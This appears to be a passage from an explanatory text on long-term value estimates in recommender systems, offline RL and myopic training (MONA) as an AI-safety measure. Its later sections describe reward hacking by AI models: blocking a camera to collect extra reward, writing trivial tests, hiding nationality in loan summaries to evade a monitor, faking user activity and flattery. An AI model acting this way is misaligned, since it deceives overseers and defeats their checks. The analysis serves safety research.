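Recommender systems allow a cleaner comparison, because a company can randomly assign users to a short-sighted or a far-sighted ranking. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) replaced one component of the score that ranks videos on YouTube's homepage. The existing version predicted how much a user would engage with a video right away. The new version, SlateQ, predicted total engagement from that video and later visits, discounting later engagement by the time that had passed.

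The name refers to the "slate" of videos shown together on the screen. The number of possible slates is enormous, so Ie and colleagues assumed that a user picks at most one video at a time and that the others don't affect what happens next. The value of a slate is then the average of its videos' values, weighted by the chance that the user picks each one. The system only has to estimate a value for each video, and it ranks the videos by that value multiplied by the predicted chance of a click.

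The live test lasted three weeks and covered a small share of YouTube's traffic. Both versions used the same network structure and user information, and both ranked videos greedily. Users with the long-term ranking engaged for longer per session, and the difference was statistically significant throughout. Ie and colleagues plotted the size of the gain over time but gave no overall figure. The test comes close to isolating the effect of the estimate's horizon, because the other predictions in the score stayed the same.

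Spotify's test with podcasts gives effect sizes and a longer follow-up. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, started from a system that recommended the show a user was most likely to try. They multiplied that probability by a second prediction:

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with the show).

The second prediction covers about 60 days after the first listen, with no discounting inside that window. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying show A, whose listeners come back on one later day, and a 6% chance of trying show B, whose listeners come back on nine. Show A scores 0.2 and show B scores 0.6, so the new system recommends show B, although the user is less likely to try it.

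In the first live test, each user saw a single recommendation on the home screen, and Spotify recorded their listening for the next 60 days. The control group's system used the same prediction of a first listen but left out the later days. Maystre and colleagues compared the groups only among the 63% of users for whom the systems in the test would not all have picked the same show. The long-term ranking increased the minutes users spent listening to the recommended show by 81% and the number of days they listened to it by 32%. It also led to fewer first listens, so it gave up some immediate reward for a larger later one, as investing in A does.

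This design matches the definition of Q^π unusually well, because the new system made one choice, after which people received the usual recommendations. The predictions were almost perfectly calibrated. They might not have been, because Maystre and colleagues had trained the model on data from people who discovered shows anywhere in the app, including through search. In surrogate index terms, the link between a first listen and later listening did not depend on how the first listen came about.

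A second test lasted nine weeks and changed a whole row of podcast recommendations every time the user opened the home screen. The new policy kept making the choices, so the test went beyond a single deviation from the old policy. By the eighth week, users with the long-term ranking listened to 1.7% more podcast minutes across the app. Listening to newly discovered shows rose by 6.2%, and 5.4% more users found at least one show that they kept listening to. The 1.7% is much smaller than the 81% mainly because it is measured against all podcast listening, most of which did not depend on this row. It is also stronger evidence in one respect, because total listening would not rise if recommended shows only displaced others.

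The full gain took weeks to appear, so early data would have understated it. By 2024, Spotify was using the method to make recommendations to hundreds of millions of listeners.

Maystre and colleagues had to restrict what their estimate covered to make it precise enough. A single recommendation has such a small effect on someone's total listening over two months that they compare measuring it to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. They therefore predicted only later listening to the recommended show and assumed that recommending it would not affect other listening. In an illustrative experiment, this kind of modeling reduced the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a general-purpose method. The estimate is far-sighted about one show but leaves out other effects, such as the listening lost when a bad recommendation makes the user close the app.

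A newer live test, of the mental-health chatbot Ash, doesn't isolate the effect of the return estimate because retention was only one part of the score.

Both recommender studies beat a short-sighted system using the existing policy's values, as the policy improvement theorem allows, without needing Q*. Ie and colleagues compared the two kinds of values in a simulation where users chose videos by a different rule from the one the system assumed. Compared with random recommendations, short-sighted ranking raised engagement by 2.3%, one improvement step on the current policy's values raised it by 4.3%, and the best version that estimated Q* raised it by 4.8%. The wrong assumption probably hurt the Q* version more, because that version also used the assumed rule during training. Methods that estimated Q* also did better in other simulations, where the system assumed the right rule.

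### One improvement step on a fixed log

A company with a fixed log can estimate the logged policy's values, improve the policy once and stop, or it can keep estimating each new policy's values from the same log and improving again. If the values were exact, more rounds would never make the policy worse. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that stopping after one round was often better in practice.

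The experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. Scores run from about 0 for random behavior to about 100 for an expert. The one-step method estimates the action values of the policy that produced the log, then trains a new policy to favor high-value actions while staying close to the logged behavior. At least one of three versions of this method beat the best published result from methods that repeat these two steps on 10 of 16 datasets, and tied it on one more.

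Published results can differ for many reasons, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran one-step and repeated versions of the same algorithm. The table shows each version's average score over three walking or running robots. The third column gives the scores for several complete rounds of fitting and improvement, and the fourth gives the scores for a method that alternates tiny updates of the estimate and the policy.

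| Source of the log | One step | Several rounds | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 75 | 57 | 59 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 102 | 90 | 95 |
| Random behavior | 7 | 11 | 10 |

They give two reasons why repetition can hurt. After the first round, the new policy takes actions that are rarer in the log, so there is less data for estimating its values. Each round also selects actions that the estimate overrates, and the next estimate builds on those errors. The repeated methods often improved at first and then collapsed.

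Random behavior was the exception, particularly for the running robot, where alternating updates scored 16 and one step scored 7. A log of random actions covers many possibilities and so provides more data for estimating a new policy's values. But the random policy's own values give little information about skilled behavior, since a robot that moves at random seldom reaches a position from which it could run well. The three-state problem was easier in that one round of improvement using the random learner's values was enough.

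Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend repeated rounds for large logs with good coverage, and a single round when the logged policy is already fairly good but took a narrow range of actions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that repeated methods can find better policies when errors don't build up from round to round. It also describes a compromise, implicit Q-learning, which moves its value estimates toward those of a better policy while using only logged actions. The policy is trained separately, so training it doesn't push the value estimates toward actions without data.

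The comparison between one and several rounds tests how often to refit an estimate, and all the estimates in it had a long horizon. Comparing the one-step method with plain imitation of the log tests whether the estimate itself matters. One version of the method imitates the log but gives more weight to actions with a high advantage. For a one-legged robot learning from a mixed log, this raised the score from 21 with plain imitation to 94. The gain was smaller on other logs, for example from 50 to 57 for the same robot and the log of a partly trained policy. Another version samples several actions from the imitating policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value, much as a company might choose among sampled replies. It scored 77 on the mixed log. These comparisons show the benefit of having an estimate, but not how much of that benefit comes from the long horizon.

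Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, tested whether several small improvement steps are safer than one large step. They trained a chain of up to four policies on nine D4RL datasets. The first policy had to stay close to the logged actions, and each later one close to the policy before it. They compared this with a standard one-step method, across a range of settings for how far the policy could move in total.

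When the total step was small, the two approaches were about equal, at 69 for the chain of four and 67 for the single step. When it was medium, the chain averaged 80 and the single step 42. When it was very large, both did badly, at 41 and 19. The chain therefore helped mainly by working over a wider range of total step sizes.

But the estimate was not frozen in these runs. The first policy in the chain also supplied the actions for the estimate's bootstrapped targets, and it stayed closer to the log than the single-step policy did. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with implicit Q-learning, where the policy has no influence on the estimate. Extra steps helped on some datasets, but on two logs from expert policies they ruined a policy that had done well after one step.

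For a frozen estimate like the retention predictor, these results favor a single, limited improvement that stays close to the logged replies. Training longer against the same predictor, or refitting it to the same log for the new policy, risks exploiting its errors. A second round would be safer with new data. The main difference between IterPO and the repeated methods on D4RL is that IterPO collects new conversations before each refit.

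If training stops after one round, the assistant may remain partly short-sighted, like the three-state learner that starts from "always cash". The D4RL results don't contradict this, because they come from tasks where the logged policy had often done well enough for its values to favor better behavior. A company can't be sure that its own logs are like that.

The robot experiments also had the advantage of running in a simulator, where Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six settings of each method and reported the best. A company would have to try each setting on real users and wait for their long-term outcomes.

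## Does short-sighted training stay safer when its reward predicts the future?

Some AI safety researchers favor a discount factor of zero because a learner that gains nothing from later rewards has no reason to set up improper ways of getting them. This argument holds fairly well when the reward is a person's judgment of whether an action looks useful. It mostly fails when the reward is an accurate estimate of recorded outcomes, because that estimate rewards every step that leads to a good record, including steps that are part of cheating. A smaller difference from long-horizon training remains, because a fixed estimate cannot reward effects it does not predict.

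### The safety case

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if at least two of its steps are needed for the high return. They consider such hacks harder to detect than single bad actions, because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones and a long plan can lead to situations that no overseer has seen before.

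The three-state problem, with its numbers unchanged, contains such a hack if we suppose that the 10 in state C is a false reading. Investing in state A gives the learner access to a sensor, and investing in state B breaks it. The broken sensor then reports a payment of 10 that nobody received. The designer would prefer the learner to cash in while in state A, for a real payment of 2.

As before, a learner with a discount of 0.9 invests twice, which now breaks the sensor, while a zero-discount learner trained on the same recorded reward cashes. The main attraction of short-sighted training is that it works even if the designer does not know about the fault, whereas penalizing a hack requires someone to notice it first.

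But this learner also passes up legitimate actions that sacrifice immediate reward for a later benefit. To be useful on long tasks, it needs a reward that includes some kind of forecast, and the argument that it is safe then depends on where the forecast comes from.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that short-sighted training loses its safety advantage once the learner becomes competitive. To train the learner on a long task, an overseer has to score each action by its probable consequences. More money, computing power or influence helps with most tasks, so an accurate overseer will give high scores to actions that gain them. The learner is then rewarded for seeking power, as it would be in ordinary training. In support, Ngo pointed out that a long-horizon reward can be constructed from any table of immediate scores, so every short-sighted setup has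 a far-sighted counterpart with the same best policies.

He also thought short-sighted training was harder to oversee. A Go program can learn from a rule that recognizes a won game, but an overseer who scores every move immediately has to understand the game better than the program does. Similarly, if an assistant sends an email, an ordinary overseer can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward, but the overseer of a zero-discount learner has to judge the email when it is sent.

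Immediate scoring may not prevent manipulation either. Ngo imagined a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and is scored on each one. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the planned book contains effective propaganda, an overseer who imagines it in enough detail may be persuaded by it and score the first paragraph higher. An overseer who imagines less detail is safer from the propaganda but can't judge plans that depend on detail, such as a rocket design.

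### Shah's reply and the size of errors

Rohin Shah, later senior author on MONA, accepted that perfect approval and perfect reward are interchangeable, but argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while a small error in approval probably won't. A reward for collecting berries gives a capable learner a reason to seize resources and resist interference, whether or not anyone wanted that. Approval gives it such a reason only if the overseer thinks seizing resources is a good idea. Ngo answered that an overseer who notices a power grab can also penalize it through an ordinary reward.

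If "small" means a small error in every state, neither method has a better worst-case bound. A policy that is optimal for a reward wrong by at most ε at every step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return, and the same bound holds for a policy that chooses greedily on action values wrong by at most ε.

Shah's argument works better when the error is large but confined to one place. In the broken-sensor problem, the recorded reward is wrong only in C, but this changes what a long-horizon learner does in A and B. Suppose instead that an overseer judges each action separately and wrongly approves of collecting in C. A zero-discount learner would collect if it were in C, but it would have no reason to go there.

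This protection requires the overseer's errors in different states to be independent. A value estimate connects these errors, because the label for investing in B contains the value of C, and the label for investing in A contains the value of B. An error of 10 in C becomes an error of 9 in B and 8.1 in A. So Shah's argument applies to a person who judges each reply on its own, but much less to a predictor fitted to returns.

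### Overseers who look at outcomes first

Shah pointed out that an overseer could watch a whole episode before approving or disapproving of each action in it. This would reduce the disadvantage of short-sighted training, because the overseer would no longer have to predict everything in advance.

Ngo replied that judging actions in hindsight would also give up the safety advantage. If a series of actions misleads the overseer about how good the final state is, an overseer who looks back from that state will approve of all the actions that led to it. This has the same effect as propagating a high final reward backwards. Supporters of short-sighted training therefore can't claim both the performance that comes from observing outcomes and the safety that comes from not observing them. Shah agreed that if the concern is manipulation over N steps, the overseer should judge before N steps have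 passed.

They still disagreed about whether an overseer can judge actions by anything other than their expected consequences. Shah thought it could, at least when it is more capable than the learner, for example because other AI systems assist it. In his experience, people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb and forecast consequences only in unfamiliar situations. Ngo expected any approval good enough to train a competitive system to amount to a forecast of outcomes. The retention predictor is the clearest example of this because it only forecasts an outcome.

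### Short-sighted training and far-sighted reasoning

Both accepted that short-sighted training can still produce a network that reasons about the long term. The network may best find the reply with the highest estimated retention by predicting how the user will react over the coming weeks, even though its reward depends only on that reply.

A trained system may also act on aims that its reward did not directly encourage. In response to Ngo's argument, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue hacks for reasons of its own if developers succeed in giving it a stable character.

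Decisions outside the training algorithm can also bring back a long horizon. Suppose a company trains ten assistants with a discount of zero, measures how many users each keeps for 90 days, and deploys the one that keeps the most. The company has selected for a later outcome even though no training update rewarded one. Repeating this process favors whatever raises 90-day retention, including effects that the predictor ignores.

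### MONA's objective and its rule for approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the learner chooses

π(s) = the action a that maximizes rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment, and rᴬ is approval, an overseer's judgment of how much the action improves later prospects. Farquhar and colleagues want the learner to have no reason to carry out a plan unless its steps look useful to the overseer. They do not require the overseer to recognize a hack.

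Their central theorem describes which parts of the world such a learner has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A learner has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to something its objective counts. For an ordinary learner, the following path matters:

action → resulting state → later states → later rewards.

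An objective that counts later rewards gives the learner an incentive to control everything on the path from its action to those rewards. MONA's objective counts only the present reward and approval, so the learner has an incentive to control these and the immediate result of its action, but not any later state or reward.

The proof is short because the diagram already contains the important assumption, that no arrow leads from later states to the approval. If an overseer lets events run on and bases approval on what happens, there is a new path:

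action → resulting state → later states → approval.

The incentive to control later states then returns, although the learner's discount is still zero.

This is why MONA's main rule is that approval must not depend on an action's observed consequences. The overseer may use a hand-written formula, human ratings, a model of those ratings or another AI system's assessment. The overseer may also take a long time to judge an action, for instance by commissioning a research project. The rule excludes methods that work backwards from final results to produce a reward for each step, a common way to train language models on multi-step problems.

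The learner can still make a single action look better than it is. MONA does not address flattery, for example, because a flattering reply can earn a high rating without any later actions.

### When exact foresight brings the hack back

Two other theorems in the MONA paper restate known results with approval in place of the value estimate. The first restates that greedy choice on Q* is optimal. The second restates the policy improvement theorem, and it implies that a learner trained on approval that reflects an expert's values does at least as well as the expert.

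Farquhar and colleagues present the first theorem as evidence that short-sighted training can perform well, but the theorem also applies to faulty rewards. In the broken-sensor problem, the best policy for the recorded reward breaks the sensor. A zero-discount learner therefore breaks it too if its approval equals the true values of that reward. The learner avoids the hack only if its approval differs from those values.

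Their main gridworld experiment meets this condition. In Camera Dropbox, a learner on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the recorded reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in, but the learner can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Step penalties total at most 0.5, so this hack earns at least 1.5, while the intended behavior earns less than 1.

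For the approval, Farquhar and colleagues used the values of the best policy under a corrected reward, which subtracts 1 for every box after the first. They then varied the number of steps over which the learner optimized. With a horizon of one step, the learner did not learn to block the camera, but blocking became more common as the horizon grew.

Random noise in the approval made short-sighted learners fail at the task more often. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without hacking, even when the noise was large. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the learner could also look further ahead before it began to hack.

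The short horizon kept the learner from discovering the hack and could also undo it. In one test, training began with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch.

According to one description of the setup, the approval is added to the reward at every step, so the learners with longer horizons may have counted the same future rewards several times. This can't fully explain their hacking, because blocking the camera is already the best plan under the recorded reward alone.

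A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee safety. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which a learner that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, so return does not rise steadily with the horizon. A short-sighted learner could also learn the first part of a hack by accident, because that part happens to be rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a training process that searches for the whole plan.

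### Two tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models on two tasks with two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA received the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced the first.

In the programming task, a model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program that had to pass them. An automatic rater checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. Over ten runs, the MONA model had a lower recorded reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

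In the loan task, a model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct label, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

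The ordinarily trained model scored higher than that, although the monitor penalized almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's performance dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still gave much the same result. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

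### A frozen policy as the forecaster

A variation on the loan task comes closest to training on a value estimate. Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model instead of a rater, let that model decide, and used the reward for its decision as approval for the summary. The learner's discount was still zero, and its own later decisions did not affect the reward for its summary.

The hack returned. The learner began to write summaries that indirectly conveyed the applicant's nationality, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. The frozen model had no instructions to cooperate, but its ordinary reactions to the summaries were predictable enough for the learner to use them.

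Each of these approvals is a Monte Carlo sample of Q^π, where π is the frozen model. The learner therefore did one round of policy improvement with real returns, and it learned the hack from that round alone.

Farquhar and colleagues also examined how much the multi-step hack relied on coordination between its two steps. They took summaries from different stages of ordinary training and compared how much reward the learner and a frozen model earned when making decisions based on them. Early on, the learner had little advantage, so the first version of the hack needed little coordination. Later, the learner became better than the frozen model at using its own summaries. Approval from a frozen policy removes the incentive for this private coordination, but it leaves the incentive to influence the next decision-maker.

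### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the broken-sensor problem, where cashing in A scores 2. It assumes the overseer does not know about the fault and thinks B is useful only for cashing there, which scores 1.

| How the approval arises | Score for investing in A | Learner's choice in A |
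|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | 0.9 | Cash |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the AI continues | 0.9 | Cash |
| A more powerful predictor forecasts the recorded reward | 8.1 | Invest |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | 0.9 + 7.2p | Invest if p is above about 15% |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | 8.1, or 0.9 if the simulator lacks the fault | Invest, or cash |
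| The AI finishes the task in reality | 8.1 | Invest |

The first method is very restrictive because the learner gets approval only for steps the overseer could build on. The second requires the overseer to understand why an action helps, but not to be able to carry out the rest of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments.

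A more powerful predictor could be a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Delegating the forecast therefore creates the new problem of making sure the predictor reports what the overseer would want to know.

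In the fourth row, p is the probability that the overseer unknowingly breaks the sensor, so the learner has an incentive to nudge the overseer toward that mistake. The overseer has the same role here as the frozen model in the loan task.

Letting the AI finish the task in a perfect simulator creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator removes some of those incentives, because the AI gets no reward for exploiting features of the real world that the simulator lacks. If the AI finishes the task in reality and the overseer calculates approval from the actual rewards, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning.

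### Where an estimate fitted to real outcomes belongs

The retention predictor breaks MONA's rule because its labels are observed consequences. However, its score for a reply depends on what earlier users did rather than what this user will do, so using it isn't simply ordinary reinforcement learning. After one fit to a log, the score most resembles the average result of letting a frozen policy, here the old assistant, finish the task in reality many times.

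The safety of short-sighted training then depends on what the old assistant did. If the assistant always cashed, then after the first round the learner still cashes when it is in A, but if the assistant broke the sensor often enough in B, the learner is trained to go to B in the first round.

Refitting the value estimate makes the training more like ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose again that the old assistant always cashed, but the log also contains a few exploratory runs in which the sensor broke. As in the earlier policy iteration example, the learner adopts the last step of the hack in the first round and the whole hack after the refit. If the values are exact, repeating these rounds leads to the best policy for the recorded reward, whether or not that policy is honest.

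This conflicts with the remedy for inaccurate estimates, which is to refit the predictor on new outcomes. Refitting corrects a predictor that overrates some replies, but it also trains the predictor to give high scores to any trick that produced a good record. A company that never refits is better protected against new tricks but leaves the predictor's mistakes uncorrected.

Replacing human raters with a retention predictor is therefore a larger change than it seems, even though the assistant still trains on one reply at a time with a discount of zero. A rater can give a low score to a reply they think is manipulative, but the predictor gives that reply a high score if similar replies kept users active.

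### Learned approval in a small replication

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when a learned model replaces the exact approval. Heath started from data that the MONA team had released. At the end of ordinary training, the learner hacked the reward by blocking the camera and collecting twice in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, it hacked in 0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the released data, so they are not an independent replication.

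Heath built the learned approval from two simple classifiers fitted to sampled states and actions. One estimated the probability of intended behavior, the other estimated the probability of hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. None of the runs with learned approval returned to frequent hacking. The best run had no observed hacking, but the learner behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

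That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings had only one run. Heath points out that a learner that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might have produced more intended behavior, more hacking, or both.

The labels also made the problem easier than the one MONA is meant to solve, because one classifier learned from examples that someone had already recognized and marked as hacking. Retention data have no such labels, so a user who stays because the assistant misled them counts the same as one who stays because it helped.

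### Equal policies, different incentives

Even if an estimate is exact and both kinds of learner have the same best policies, their incentives differ when the world changes. Suppose that when the company fitted the estimate, the sensor worked correctly and C paid nothing. Investing in A then scores 0.9, and both learners cash. Later, a software update introduces the fault.

A long-horizon learner that still explores will sometimes reach C and receive a reward of 10, and training then reinforces the two steps that led there. Investing in A still scores 0.9 for the zero-discount learner, however often C yields 10, because the fixed estimate gives no credit for an effect it does not predict. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about imperfect simulators.

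For the retention-trained assistant, this matters most for tampering with the records. Suppose the assistant had access to software tools and found a way to make absent users appear active. Training on the recorded activity on day 90 would reward this, but training on a fixed predictor's scores would not, unless the predictor happened to score such replies highly. Ngo granted that the two forms of training can differ when a learner can tamper with its own feedback. But he thought a learner would rarely discover such tampering by accident, so the greater danger was a system that already intended to do it.

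The same limitation is a drawback when the unpredicted effect is good. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which top players first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught this move, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, when the risks from undetected hacks seemed limited, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

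The zero-discount learner also has an incentive to raise the estimate itself, which a learner trained on real returns lacks. If the estimate comes from a human overseer, the learner can raise it through persuasion. If it comes from a fixed predictor, the learner raises it by finding replies that the predictor overrates, and greedy choice favors such replies even without any intent to deceive. For example, if the predictor overrates praise, the assistant will learn to praise people even when praise doesn't keep them as users, which real returns would give it no reason to do.

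Praise of this kind is a single-step hack, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent. This depends on how much the assistant can do in one step. They advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. If a single reply can include an hour of work with software tools, the assistant can carry out a long plan before anyone scores it, even with a discount of zero between replies.
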